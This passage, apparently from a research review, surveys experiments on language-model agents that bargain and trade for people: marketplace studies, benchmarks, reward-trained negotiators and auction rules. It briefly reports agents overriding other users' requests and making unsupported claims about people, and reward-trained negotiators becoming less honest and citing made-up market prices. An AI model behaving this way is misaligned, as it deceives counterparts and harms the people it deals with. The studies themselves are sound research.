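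These price differences moved surplus from one person to another without adding any. The number of deals is a better sign of new surplus, and people with Opus completed about two more deals each than people with Haiku. But an extra deal is a gain only if the person wanted the item, and the number of deals doesn't show that.

A broken folding bike went for $38 when Haiku sold it and $65 when Opus, a stronger model, sold it to the same buyer. The agents reached the higher price through an easy compromise. The buyer's agent had volunteered in its first post that it had up to $100 to spend. The seller's agent suggested $75, the buyer's agent offered $55, and they settled halfway.

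### Telling an agent to bargain hard

Some employees told their agents to open with very low offers, while others asked theirs to be friendly. In the Vaccaro competition, warmer prompts had produced more agreements. In Project Deal, aggressive instructions had no statistically significant effect on whether an item sold. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more for the items they sold, but they had named asking prices about $26 higher on average in their interviews. Once the analysis accounted for those asking prices, the difference shrank to about $1 and could easily have been chance. Aggressive buyers paid 56 cents more than others, which could also have been chance.

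This is weaker evidence than the comparison between models. People chose their own instructions, and those who asked for hard bargaining may have differed in other ways. A high asking price is also a common way to bargain hard, so adjusting for it may remove part of the effect the analysis was meant to find.

The estimate for buyers is also imprecise. Its reported p-value of 0.778 implies a plausible range from a saving of about $3 to an extra cost of about $4.50, so aggressive instructions could have saved buyers as much as the stronger model did. The evidence that the model mattered is stronger than the evidence that the instructions had no effect.

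### Whether people noticed a weaker agent

After the trading, people rated their deals on a scale from "unfair to one party" to "unfair to the other". Deals by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku agents 4.06, almost exactly in the middle. People were slightly, but not significantly, more satisfied with Opus's deals. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred what they got with Opus and 11 preferred what they got with Haiku. Anthropic concluded that people with the weaker model did not notice their disadvantage.

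The survey showed participants their results from all four markets, without naming the models, and they did not clearly prefer the ones where Opus had represented them. This counts against the physicist Andrea Baronchelli's explanation in *Who governs the swarm?* (2026) that people could see the deal they got but not the one they might have got. That would be true of an ordinary market, where each person has one agent and one outcome.

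Price may have been only a small part of people's payoff. Half of the items sold for $12 or less, and whether someone wanted the item may have mattered more than two or three dollars. If so, the rankings are closer to people's true payoffs than the prices are, and Opus's advantage in the rankings is uncertain. The survey was also too small to detect a moderate preference. With 28 people, at least 20 would have had to choose Opus for the result to be statistically significant. The fairness ratings are ambiguous too, because an average near 4 could come from fair deals or from deals that were unfair in opposite directions.

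In the oddest purchase, an agent bought an employee the exact model of snowboard he already owned. The agent had judged his taste correctly, but a second identical snowboard was presumably worth much less to him. An additive payoff table would miss this because it gives an item the same points whatever else the person has. The mistake was in the choice of item, so bargaining for a lower price would not have corrected it.

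### Trading books after a five-minute chat

Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) directly measured how well agents understood their owners, which prices cannot measure. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and had a five-minute chat with Claude about what they liked to read. Their agents then pitched the books, haggled and made deals on an open trading floor. The participants also ranked ten books by interest, and the researchers used these rankings to score how well each agent represented its owner.

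The agents' rankings agreed with their owners' on 61% of pairs. Ten books make 45 pairs, so a typical agent ordered about 27 correctly, compared with 22 or 23 by guessing. Anthropic calls this "surprisingly good for such a short conversation", but it is still much closer to guessing than to the perfect ordering a payoff table would give.

Such errors could prevent worthwhile trades. Suppose swapping two books would benefit both owners. If each owner's agent has a 61% chance of ranking the two books correctly, and the agents' errors are independent, both will favour the swap only 37% of the time. If the swap would leave both owners worse off, both agents will wrongly favour it 15% of the time. More skilful haggling would not prevent these mistakes, because at least one agent would be pursuing the wrong goal.

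The actual losses depend on which pairs of books the agents ranked in the wrong order. An agent that swaps the owner's two least favourite books loses little if it can get a better one, but misplacing the favourite can lead to a large loss. Agents were probably also more accurate on pairs where the owner had a strong preference, which are the pairs that matter most.

The results fit this reasoning. The agents traded well, and Anthropic attributes most of the market's shortfall to what the agents didn't know about their owners, which is the first bracket in the formula above. A longer interview, or questions about particular books, would then help more than firmer bargaining.

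In the disclosure experiments, each agent knew its own payoffs and lacked only its counterpart's, which it could learn about from the other side's offers. An agent trading for a person can also lack information about its owner's preferences, and it can't learn from another trader's offers that its owner is tired of crime novels.

The researchers then re-ran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions. The model again affected negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did. Because the researchers set the instructions this time, the comparison avoids the main weakness of Project Deal, where the participants had written their own.

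Agents may face a further difficulty when their owners have to share something. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues (2026) tested models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba in four settings with simulated users, including a shared computing budget and a group food order. In all four, the group did worse when each user had a separate agent than when one agent served everyone. A single agent hears every user's wishes directly, but separate agents have to pass them on to one another. Some agents overrode other users' requests or made unsupported claims about other people. Poor coordination also played a part (larger teams sometimes stalled), so the experiment does not isolate the effect of missing information.

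### Accepting whatever comes first

With simulated customers, researchers can give the agent a request in words and still calculate the right answer. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, did this at Microsoft with up to 100 customers and 300 businesses, which were either Mexican restaurants or building contractors. A customer might want a plate of crispy flautas somewhere with outdoor seating and live music. The customer's agent searches for businesses, questions their agents, receives proposals and pays for one. The customer's payoff is:

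U = V × F − P

The customer's payoff is V × F − P. V is the value of having the request met, set at twice the average price of the items. F is 1 if the purchase meets every requirement and 0 otherwise, and P is the price paid. If flautas cost $11 on average, V is $22. A restaurant that meets every requirement gives the customer a payoff of 10 if it charges $12 and 13 if it charges $9. A restaurant that charges $8 but lacks the required live music gives −8. Total surplus falls when the purchase misses a requirement but not when the customer overpays, because the restaurant gains the extra money.

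When the software gave each agent the three best-matching businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the highest possible total payoff for customers. The agents did worse when they had to search for themselves. Most of the commercial models still beat a program that picked the cheapest restaurant with the right menu without checking its amenities, so they had evidently learned something useful by talking to the businesses.

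Customers did worse when the search returned more businesses. In the larger restaurant market, going from three results to 100 cut their total payoff by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 (run with minimal reasoning) and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many they saw.

Agents also favoured whichever business made the first proposal. Bansal and colleagues found that responding quickly gave a business 10 to 30 times as large an advantage as making a better offer. In the most extreme case, according to a later account by Microsoft Research, agents accepted the first proposal 93% of the time. The two problems may be connected, because an agent with a long list may write to some unsuitable businesses and accept an offer from one of them if it replies first.

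This quick acceptance resembles the early agreements in AgenticPay, but the agent has not necessarily conceded anything. It may have stopped looking. Telling it to bargain harder with the first restaurant would not help if a better one is further down the list.

### Poor deals with the payoff in hand

Microsoft Research's *SocialReasoning-Bench* (2026) suggests that missing information doesn't always explain poor bargaining in everyday tasks, because its agents are given their user's payoffs and still get poor deals. In one task, an agent schedules a meeting for a user who values each time slot between 0 and 1, and the other side's preferences are the reverse. In the other, an agent buys a product for a user with a reservation price. The counterpart is always Gemini 3 Flash, which always makes the first proposal, and the talks last at most ten rounds.

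The main measure, outcome optimality, is the user's share of what the two sides divide. For a purchase, that is the buyer's share of the surplus, as in TERMS-Bench. If the buyer's limit is 80, the seller's is 40 and they agree on 78, the score is 0.05. A perfect score would require a price of 40, which sellers have little reason to accept, so a fair standard is well below 1.

The four models tested were GPT-4.1, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. They nearly always completed the task, but all of them scored at or near zero in the purchases. They did better in scheduling, though on average they still settled below the midpoint.

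A second measure, due diligence, helps explain why. It compares each of the agent's decisions with those of a simple program that gathers information, opens with the user's best option and concedes only when better options have run out. GPT-4.1 barely negotiated. In 95% of purchases, it matched the program less than half the time and got a poor price. The other three models made reasonable moves, matching the program at least half the time in roughly 90% of purchases, but still ended up near the seller's ideal price in those purchases.

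These scores are much lower than those in TERMS-Bench, where GPT-5.4 took 53% of the surplus from a scripted counterpart. The set-up could explain some of the difference. In SocialReasoning-Bench the seller's opening price is always above the buyer's limit, so a buyer that accepts any price within its limit will get almost nothing. The basic prompt also gives only the agent's role and tools, whereas TERMS-Bench tells agents to maximise their payoff. The prompt cannot explain the whole difference, since explicit guidance to pursue the user's interest raised GPT-5.4's score in the purchases by only 0.12.

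The benchmark cannot test whether agents find trades that benefit both sides. Price only divides the surplus, and the two sides have opposed preferences over time slots, so no slot is better for both. The low scores do show that agents can know exactly what their user wants and still serve the counterpart better.

### What people reveal and what tables reveal

Microsoft Research acknowledges that its scores ignore relationships. An agent that pushes a senior executive into an inconvenient slot could score well and damage its user's career. Mark, a participant in Project Deal, asked his agent to help his coworkers take up new hobbies, and said it was important "to be thought of as nice and not a haggler". If his agent sold something cheaply, it may have maximised his payoff, even though the sale would look like weak bargaining on any measure based on price. Experiments with people can reveal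 wishes that nobody would have thought to put in a table, and can test whether an agent understood those wishes.

They are much less suited to measuring how much surplus the agents left unclaimed, because researchers would have to know how much each person would have gained from deals that never happened. If each person takes home one book, complete rankings are enough to check whether the result is Pareto-efficient, meaning that no further exchange, even among three or more people, would leave everyone in it better off. But rankings don't show whether someone's second choice is almost as good as the first or hardly worth reading, so researchers still need numerical payoffs, as in the laboratory games, to calculate the joint surplus.

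Both of Anthropic's markets also had unusual participants. The traders in Project Deal were volunteers who worked together and received $100 each for taking part, and their employer had made the agents. About 46% said they would pay for such a service, but that is a poor guide to what the public would do. Self-selection is less of a problem for the price comparison, because participants were randomly assigned a model. Still, strangers or businesses might exploit a weak agent more ruthlessly than colleagues' agents did, so the price gap could well be larger elsewhere.

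Project Deal compared only two Claude models, and Anthropic was studying its own products. But it published the finding that its cheaper model got customers worse deals, which they may not have noticed, even though this was awkward for a company that sells models at different prices.

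## Instructions and training meant to make agents follow the payoff

In Microsoft's purchasing tests, agents were told the most their user would pay and still agreed to prices close to that limit. Developers can try to correct this by stating a payoff in the prompt, telling the agent how to pursue it, or training the model on the payoffs it earns, which is the only one of the three that changes the model itself.

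### Why a payoff in a prompt is not a reward

A line such as "you gain one point for each dollar below $150" gives the model information it can use to compare offers, and a model trained to follow instructions will usually try to increase its score. But the model receives nothing when the negotiation ends. Its weights, the internal numbers that determine its replies, stay the same however good or bad the deal was, so it will bargain the same way in a new conversation.

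Reinforcement learning uses payoffs to change the model itself. The training software runs the same negotiation several times and compares each attempt's payoff with the average of the others. Suppose four attempts earn 20, 40, 50 and 90 points. The 90-point attempt beat the others' average by about 53, so the software adjusts the model's weights to make that attempt's messages and offers more likely. The 20-point attempt fell 40 short, so its messages and offers become less likely. Over thousands of negotiations, the model shifts toward whatever earned high payoffs, including tactics that nobody asked for.

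### Stating a payoff

In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) tested whether a stated payoff would stop agents from giving way to one another. In this study, which involved debate rather than bargaining, three agents answered a question, read one another's answers and reasoning, and revised their answers over two rounds. The majority's final answer counted as the group's. The questions tested common sense, general knowledge and school mathematics, and the agents ran on various combinations of GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B.

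Debate often made the groups less accurate. For example, the accuracy of a group with one Llama and two Mistral agents fell from 40% to 28% on general knowledge. Agents changed correct answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse, and they were most likely to abandon a correct answer when no other agent shared it.

The researchers told the agents that each correct answer would earn a payoff of 1 and each wrong answer 0, and that their goal was to maximise the total. The idea came from studies of people, in which small payments for correct answers had reduced partisan bias on factual questions about politics. The stated payoff did not significantly reduce the agents' harmful changes of mind, and in many cases it increased them.

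Only part of this result applies to bargaining. The debaters could not calculate their payoffs, because they did not know the right answers. An agent that thought the others were probably right would have maximised its expected payoff by copying them, so the payoff gave it no particular reason to keep its own answer. The payoff also added little because the ordinary prompt already asked for answers "as accurately as possible". A bargaining agent with a payoff table, however, can compare an offer with its fallback whatever the others say. Still, the experiment suggests that announcing a reward is not enough to make a model keep its answer when others disagree, at least for small models from 2024 or earlier.

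### Telling an agent how to negotiate

Jiang and Akçakır (2025), in *Explicit Cooperation Shapes Human-Like Multi-Agent LLM Negotiation*, studied the effect of telling agents to cooperate in role-plays with fallback options. Agents without that instruction had a success rate 50% to 80% lower, in relative terms, than agents with it. They also did 50% to 60% worse than people had in earlier studies. Giving them an agreeable personality made little difference, unlike in Keluskar and colleagues' price negotiations.

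The published abstract does not name the models or define success. If success means reaching any agreement, the instruction produced more deals but not necessarily better ones. It may also have changed the agents' goal, since an agent that tries to accommodate its counterpart is no longer only maximising its own payoff. Not all models need the instruction, since the leading ones reached nearly every possible deal in TERMS-Bench without it.

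General advice about manner or role has had little effect elsewhere. Instructions to negotiate aggressively made no clear difference to prices in Project Deal, and more detailed role descriptions did not stop Gemini 2.5 Flash from echoing. An instruction may help more if it gives the agent something to calculate.

Oh, Aghazada and colleagues (2026), in *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators*, did this for buyers. Their score, MERIT, combines three measures:

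score = 1.01 × surplus share + 0.88 × price reduction + 1.10 × product match

- The surplus share is the buyer's limit minus the price, divided by the buyer's limit minus the seller's cost.
- The price reduction is the seller's opening price minus the final price, divided by the opening price minus the seller's cost.
- The product match measures how closely the description of what the buyer got resembles what it wanted, with 1 for a perfect match.

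The weights come from a survey in which 180 people read pairs of negotiations and chose the better one. The combined score predicted their choices better than profit alone (0.80 versus 0.68, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect).

Suppose a buyer would pay up to $500 for a camera that cost the seller $400, and the seller opens at $550. At a price of $450, the surplus share is 0.5, the price reduction is 0.67 and the product match is 1, for a score of 2.20.

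The buyer does not know the seller's cost, so it has to estimate its score as it bargains. In one example, a Gemini 1.5 Pro buyer whose prompt included the measures inferred from the seller's concessions that the cost was probably near $400, then calculated what it would earn at a price of $450. With an ordinary prompt that told it to reason before acting, the same model planned to "feign disinterest" and see whether the seller would lower the price.

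| Buyers | Products on offer | Score, ordinary prompt → MERIT | Deals, ordinary prompt → MERIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five older models | Several | 1.36 → 1.58 | 90.3% → 99.6% |
| Six newer models | One | 1.58 → 1.75 | 96.4% → 96.6% |
| Six newer models | Several | 1.54 → 1.79 | 92.0% → 96.1% |

The newer group includes GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. When these models bargained over one product, the deal rate barely changed, so nearly all of the improvement must have come from lower prices. In the camera example, each dollar off the price adds about 0.016 to the score, so an improvement of this size would equal a price cut of about $10, all at the seller's expense. MERIT can raise the joint surplus by producing more worthwhile deals or better-matched products, but it does not reward the buyer for the seller's gain.

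Step-by-step instructions can also lower a small model's payoff. Hua, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators*, prompted a model with 4 billion parameters to infer what its counterpart wanted, choose an action and predict the reply. Its average payoff across four games fell from 0.454 to 0.353 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the researchers trained the model to imitate examples of the same reasoning written by GPT-5.2, its average rose to 0.546. Training it instead on examples that showed only the actions produced an average of 0.500.

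The trained versions that were better at predicting the counterpart's next move earned more, but skill at inferring preferences made little difference. This may help explain Cosentino and colleagues' car sale, where sellers knew what buyers wanted but got little in return for their concessions. Knowing that a buyer wants annual service is of limited use if the seller cannot predict what the buyer will give up for it.

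### Training a negotiator on its profit

In their grocery sales, Miceli-Barone and colleagues found that untrained models came close to the predictions of bargaining theory only when both sides knew both limits. Average prices then differed from an even split by no more than about 7% of the surplus. When only one side knew both limits, it should have taken most of the surplus under the theory, but it got less than half.

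The researchers then trained Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, by rewarding it with its own share of the surplus, or zero if there was no deal. It negotiated against an untrained copy of itself. When only the trained agent knew both limits, a trained buyer lowered the average price by 45% of the surplus. A trained seller raised it by 35% or 47% of the surplus, depending on the training algorithm. With the algorithm that produced the 47% increase, the average price was above the buyer's limit, so buyers lost money on average. The joint surplus is the same at every price, so it does not measure this harm.

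The trained agents also became less honest, although honesty was not part of the reward. On a language-model judge's scale from 0 to 4, honesty ratings were 0.35 lower after training for buyers and up to 0.72 lower for sellers. A judge from another developer also found a decline. Trust changed much less. When neither side knew the other's limit, trained buyers became more trusting by about 0.1 points, an increase that recurred in about ten training runs.

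The wording of the messages did not always reveal the change. In one example, the model exchanged almost the same bland pleasantries before and after training, but its offers moved beyond what the counterpart could accept. The experiment tested one small model with step-by-step reasoning switched off, so larger models might respond differently.

Hua and colleagues found a similar mixture of skill and bluffing when they trained their small model separately on six games, rewarding it for its own result. Its average score rose from 0.389 to 0.619, the same as GPT-5.1's, though the newer GPT-5.5 reached 0.708. In Microsoft's purchasing task, the untrained buyer revealed its limit or budget in 62% of its opening messages and opened at 96% of that limit. After training, it almost never revealed the limit and opened at 36% of it. In a game about dividing camping supplies, polite messages rose from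 16% to 59% and firm statements from 1% to 11%. Some trained buyers also supported their offers with made-up market prices.

*Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports a much larger gain. Its trained agent, with 30 billion parameters, claimed more than twice as much surplus as GPT-5.4 at high reasoning effort, which is strong evidence that training can correct weak bargaining. However, more surplus for the trained agent can mean less for its counterpart.

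### How rewarding each side can reduce the total

When Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained one model to seek profit in both roles by negotiating against itself, fewer negotiations ended in a deal. The two sides' combined surplus fell by up to 14% of what was available.

*Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025) includes a game that shows how this can happen even when every negotiation produces a division. In each round, two agents divide ten coins. Each coin is worth 10 points to one agent and 1 point to the other, with equal chances of either agent having the higher value. The agents exchange messages, then each requests a number of coins. If they request more than ten in total, the game divides the coins in proportion to their requests.

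If both agents request all ten coins, each gets five. The agent that values them more earns 50 points and the other earns 5, for a total of 55. If the agent that values them less requests none, the other earns 100. The table gives one agent's average payoff per round, taking both positions into account:

| | Counterpart yields when it values the coins less | Counterpart always requests all ten |
|---|---|---|
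| Agent yields when it values the coins less | 50 | 25 |
| Agent always requests all ten | 52.5 | 27.5 |

An agent earns 2.5 points more by always requesting everything, whatever its counterpart does, but this lowers the counterpart's payoff by 25 points. Training each agent on its own payoff therefore favours requesting everything, even though the joint payoff falls from 100 to 55 when both agents do it.

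The trained Qwen2.5-7B agents behaved as the table predicts. Two greedy agents, trained on their own payoff, earned 27.5 points each. Two cooperative agents, trained on the sum of both payoffs, earned 49.9 each, almost the maximum. But when a cooperative agent met a greedy one, it earned 17.5 and the greedy agent 50.6. Training on the joint payoff works well when both agents have had it, but a principal whose cooperative agent met a greedy one would do badly.

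Piche and colleagues tried to solve this with a training method called Advantage Alignment. In simplified form, the score for a move is:

own gain + β × own recent gains × counterpart's gain

Each gain is relative to the average, and β sets the strength of the second term. The method rewards moves that help the counterpart if recent rounds have gone well for the agent, and moves that hurt the counterpart if they have gone badly. The resulting agents mostly cooperated with one another, earning 41.6 points each, and lost only slightly to greedy agents, scoring 26.2 to their 30.0.

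The method is not yet reliable. Two of eight training runs still produced greedy agents, and all three runs with a model from another family, Olmo 3, broke down. The method also depends on repeated rounds, with each agent able to see after every round what the coins were worth to the other and what the other requested. A one-off sale has no later round in which an agent could punish greed.

Developers can also change how much reward they give for each extra point. In games with several issues, Hua and colleagues made the reward rise fastest around the payoff from a deal that was both efficient and fair. When that payoff is 0.6, raising the agent's payoff from 0.5 to 0.7 adds 0.29 to the reward, while raising it from 0.8 to 1 adds only 0.18. This gives the agent less reason to risk a good deal for the last few points. But the agent still gets more reward for taking more, and the formula does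 not include the counterpart's losses.

A seller trained to make a profit sometimes benefits from a larger joint surplus. In *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026), a seller faces several buyers without knowing the most each would pay. If the item costs the seller 40, finding a buyer who values it at 90 instead of one who values it at 60 raises the available surplus from 20 to 50. A reward for profit therefore encourages the seller to search for the buyer who values the item most.

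### Training on contracts with several issues

Training an agent to haggle over a price does not necessarily help it negotiate a contract with several issues. After training on the purchasing task, Hua and colleagues' model earned a lower score in a five-issue job negotiation, 0.371 compared with 0.479 before.

In *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?*, Tabacof and Joglekar (2026) trained four sizes of Google's open-weight Gemma 4 model as sellers negotiating contracts with seven to ten issues. Each seller was given its own payoff weights but not the buyer's. Its reward was its payoff scaled from 0 to 1, or −0.3 if there was no deal, minus small penalties for badly formatted messages and long negotiations. After training, each seller negotiated 1,152 times against Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, two buyers not used in training.

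The source of the gain varied in the two larger models, which have 12 billion and 31 billion parameters. The researchers trained both at a standard learning rate and, in shorter runs, at three times that rate. The learning rate controls how much each training step changes the model. The table shows how much training changed the seller's average payoff in negotiations that both the trained and untrained versions completed.

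| Seller | Learning rate | Seller's payoff | Buyer's payoff | Joint payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 billion | Standard | +0.065 | −0.057 | +0.008 |
| 31 billion | Standard | +0.078 | −0.072 | +0.005 |
| 12 billion | Tripled | +0.077 | −0.042 | +0.035 |
| 31 billion | Tripled | +0.080 | −0.039 | +0.042 |

At the standard rate, about 90% of the sellers' gain came from the buyers, and the change in the joint payoff was too small to distinguish from zero. At the tripled rate, the sellers gained about as much or slightly more, but only about half of their gain came from the buyers, and the joint payoff rose by 0.042. This increase is the best evidence in these studies that training an agent on its own payoff can also lead to better trades. It is small, since each side's payoff can range from 0 to 1, and the buyers still ended up worse off.

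This finding is also tentative, because Tabacof and Joglekar trained each version only once and chose this breakdown after seeing the main results. They did not calculate Pareto efficiency, so it is unknown how much of the available surplus the trained sellers still missed. The reason the trades improved is also unclear. At the tripled rate, the largest seller named contract terms in its first message in 99.7% of negotiations, up from 26.0% before training. This could have given it a strong starting position, but the researchers did not test whether it caused the gains.

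The choice of training partners also matters. At ten times the standard rate, the smallest seller improved mainly against GPT-5.6 Terra, which comes from the same developer as the buyers the seller had trained with. The seller may have learned those buyers' habits more than how to negotiate.

A penalty of −0.3 for a failed negotiation makes even the seller's worst possible contract better than no deal. That suits a seller with no alternative, but it would train an agent with a good fallback to accept deals it should refuse.

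Bergemann and colleagues had a related problem when training Qwen3 models to negotiate prices. Imitating example negotiations roughly doubled the models' share of the surplus but lowered their agreement rate. Reinforcement learning then restored the agreement rate, but the models lost some of the extra share. The researchers attribute the problem to a reward that did not distinguish between sensibly walking away and accepting a loss-making price. They recommend explicitly penalizing such acceptances and teaching a model to respect its limit before teaching it to bargain for more.

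## Negotiation rules, structured offers and automatic checks

A developer who cannot retrain a model can still change the rules it negotiates under. The rules can set the format of offers and the order of moves, block certain deals, or make honesty the most profitable strategy.

### Separating offers from conversation

In free conversation, "I could live with 60" might be an offer or just thinking aloud. Bergemann and colleagues had their agents make binding offers through a tool call (a command that software can read) and send ordinary messages separately, so an agent could discuss a price without committing its principal to it. A similar separation reduced echoing in the Salesforce negotiations.

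Albayaydh and Zhao designed a stricter protocol for Agent2Agent, a standard that Google announced in 2025 for communication between agents. The standard covers how agents exchange messages but doesn't address the quality of the resulting deals. In their protocol, every offer states the turn number, the deadline and the share of each issue that the sender would keep. Every acceptance identifies the offer it accepts. A program between the two agents returns a message to its sender if, for example, the turn number is wrong or the shares of an issue add up to more than 100%.

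The program also flags an offer as a possible mistake if it is worse for the sender than the sender's last offer. This means it flags every concession. In the two-issue example, it would flag both the equal concessions that lead to an even split and the one-sided concessions that lead to the best trade.

Agents can fill in a fixed format incorrectly. In the supply-chain study *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, GPT-4o-mini entered the price per unit instead of the total payment in four contracts. When the researchers removed conversation and allowed only numerical offers, the buyer's share of the surplus rose from 41.9% to 51.3% with GPT-5-mini, but surplus shifted toward the seller with the stronger Gemini models.

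The order of moves matters most when a negotiation has few moves. GPT-5.1 sellers took nearly all the surplus when they could make a single take-it-or-leave-it offer with full information. In the supply-chain negotiations, which allowed ten rounds, buyers got 54.1% of the surplus when they proposed first and 52.8% when they proposed second.

### Testing structured offers on the two-issue task

Albayaydh and Zhao tested their protocol on the two-issue task with two small models from Meta, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 4 Scout. Each model negotiated 30 times in free dialogue, 30 times with structured offers, and 30 times with both structured offers and the checking program.

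| Model | Rules | Agreement rate | Average efficiency of deals | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Free dialogue | 90% (about 97% after an audit) | 75.3% | 10.2 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Structured offers | 100% | 75.8% | 15.2 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Structured offers with checks | 100% | 78.2% | 8.3 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | Free dialogue | 93.3% | 76.1% | 9.3 points |
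| Llama 4 Scout | Structured offers | 100% | 83.5% | 6.6 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | Structured offers with checks | 100% | 82.8% | 5.8 points |

The audit shows that agreements reached in free dialogue can easily be scored as failures. The scoring program had recorded three failed negotiations for Llama 3.1 8B, but two of them had ended in agreement. In one, the agent wrote "ACCEPT" on the same line as the terms instead of on its own line. After the scores were corrected, the agreement rate with structured offers was higher by only one deal in 30 for Llama 3.1 8B and two in 30 for Llama 4 Scout, so either difference could be due to chance.

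In free dialogue, both models averaged close to the 75% that an even split earns. The two agreements that the scoring program missed were also close to even, giving one agent 60 units of A and 40 of B in one, and 57 and 43 in the other. But the study does not report how many deals were even splits, and the averages cannot show this. With the payoffs in the two-issue example, dividing each issue at random would also average 75% (with a standard deviation of about 10 points). The study also varied the payoffs, which changes what an even split earns. Whether the agents split evenly or haphazardly, they made very little use of the differences in their priorities. The free-dialogue instructions may have contributed, because they called for "a division you both find acceptable" and included no suggestion to look for trades.

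Structured offers clearly improved Llama 4 Scout's deals, closing about a third of the gap between an even split and the best trade. They had no measurable effect on Llama 3.1 8B's average.

Adding the checks did not clearly change either model's average. Albayaydh and Zhao emphasise that the checks made both models' results more consistent, but only Llama 3.1 8B's reduction in variation is too large to attribute to chance. They do not report how often the program returned a message, so it is hard to tell what produced the effect.

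In a third task, three agents had to divide five jobs, each knowing only its own costs, and all three had to accept exactly the same assignment within six rounds. They succeeded in one of 24 trials (4.2%), and that assignment was only 52.2% efficient. The researchers ran out of their daily computing allowance before finishing.

The researchers partly blame a programming mistake. The agents meant to use free dialogue received the same strict formatting instructions as the structured ones, so the trials could not compare the two. The researchers also suspect that unanimous agreement on an exact assignment was too hard for a model with 8 billion parameters. They had not saved the conversations, so they inferred these causes from the code. Among other remedies, they suggest letting a majority decide, although an outvoted agent could then lose out.

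### Blocking deals below the fallback value

An agent's software can calculate the agent's payoff from each deal before the agent accepts it, and refuse any deal worth less than the agent's fallback. This would have prevented the below-fallback votes in Sarker and colleagues' five-party games. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* recommends such a check for weaker models because instructions alone did not stop them from accepting losses. One side lost money in 36.2% of GPT-4o-mini's deals and 20.0% of Qwen2.5-14B's.

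In 109 of the 138 loss-making deals, the buyer paid more than it could expect to earn. The seller only has to compare the payment with its costs, but the buyer must also allow for uncertain demand. Suppose a buyer orders 40 units to sell at $60 each, and demand averages 40 with a standard deviation of 10. The buyer will sell about 36 units on average, because it has unsold stock when demand is low and cannot sell more than 40 when demand is high. Its expected revenue is therefore about $2,160, not $2,400. If it agrees to pay $2,250, it will lose about $90 on average.

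At a cost of $30 a unit, the seller earns $1,050 from the same deal. The joint surplus is $960, the largest possible, so the deal is fully efficient even though the buyer should refuse it. If the check ends the talks, the two sides lose that $960. If it sends the agents back to negotiate and they agree on $2,100, the buyer earns $60, the seller earns $900, and the joint surplus is unchanged. A check therefore works better if it allows another offer.

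Even a perfect check would leave most of the inefficiency. Before delay costs, the supply-chain agents fell 4.56 percentage points short of the maximum surplus. Loss-making deals accounted for 12% of that shortfall, failed negotiations for 24%, and deals that were acceptable to both sides but had poor terms for 63%.

The even split in the two-issue task is one such deal, and it passes the check because both agents do better than they would without a deal. A program with access to only one agent's payoff function cannot detect that a better trade exists. A program with access to both could suggest the trade, but it would then be acting as a mediator. The check also cannot catch a misleading argument in the messages if the offer itself is valid.

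### An auction that rewards honest bids

Some rules remove the need for strategy altogether. In a second-price auction, everyone submits a sealed bid. The highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. Suppose three bidders value an item at 40, 65 and 90. If all bid honestly, the third wins, pays 65 and gains 25. The table shows what happens if that bidder changes its bid while the others stay honest:

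| Bid | Result | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | Loses to the bid of 65 | 0 |
| 75 | Wins and pays 65 | 25 |
| 90 | Wins and pays 65 | 25 |
| 100 | Wins and pays 65 | 25 |

Bidding below one's value never reduces the price and may lose the item. Bidding above it can mean winning at a loss. If the bidder with a value of 65 bids 95, it wins, pays 90 and loses 25.

More generally, let v be a bidder's value, b its bid and h the highest bid from anyone else. Ignoring ties, its gain is:

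v − h if b > h, and 0 otherwise

The bid determines whether the bidder wins but not what it pays. The bidder wants to win exactly when its value, v, is greater than the highest competing bid, h. Bidding v ensures this, whatever the others bid. If winners paid their own bids, the bidder with a value of 90 would do better to bid just above 65, but it would have to guess what the others were bidding. Myerson and Satterthwaite's limit on two-sided bargaining does not apply to this auction, because the seller has no private cost to misstate.

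Albayaydh and Zhao ran this auction 30 times with each of their two models. The bidder whose value was 90 always won the item, so every auction was fully efficient. Llama 4 Scout's winning bid was exactly 90 in all 30 auctions, while Llama 3.1 8B's ranged from 75 to 100 and was exactly 90 in only one.

These errors did no harm because the next-highest value was only 65. If it had been 85, a bid of 75 would have lost, and the item would have gone to someone who valued it less. A company that monitored only efficiency would not have noticed the errors.

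In *Engineering Simplicity*, Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026) found that an auction's bidding format can matter as much as its payment rule. They tested four older models in auctions with three bidders and values from $0 to $49. In the sealed-bid version, the models bid below their values by an average of $0.50 to $5.30. Many planned to bid slightly less than their value to keep a profit margin, which makes sense only if winners pay their own bids.

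The researchers then used a rising price and repeatedly asked each bidder whether to stay in or leave. If everyone acts honestly, the winner and the price are the same as in the sealed-bid version, but the right choice is easier to see, because an agent should simply stay until the price reaches its value. The average shortfall dropped to between $0.10 and $1.20. In the sealed-bid version, agents also bid better when told that their bid determines whether they win, not what they pay. Asking them to predict their opponents' behaviour made their bids worse.

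Newer models bid almost exactly their values without this help, but some models' bids still depended on the wording. When the researchers described the same payment rule as a "price to win" set by the other bids, Claude Sonnet 5's average error rose from zero to $8.70, while GPT-5 was unaffected. Claude often worked out the correct strategy for a different kind of auction, in which winners pay their own bids.

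### Side payments and binding contracts

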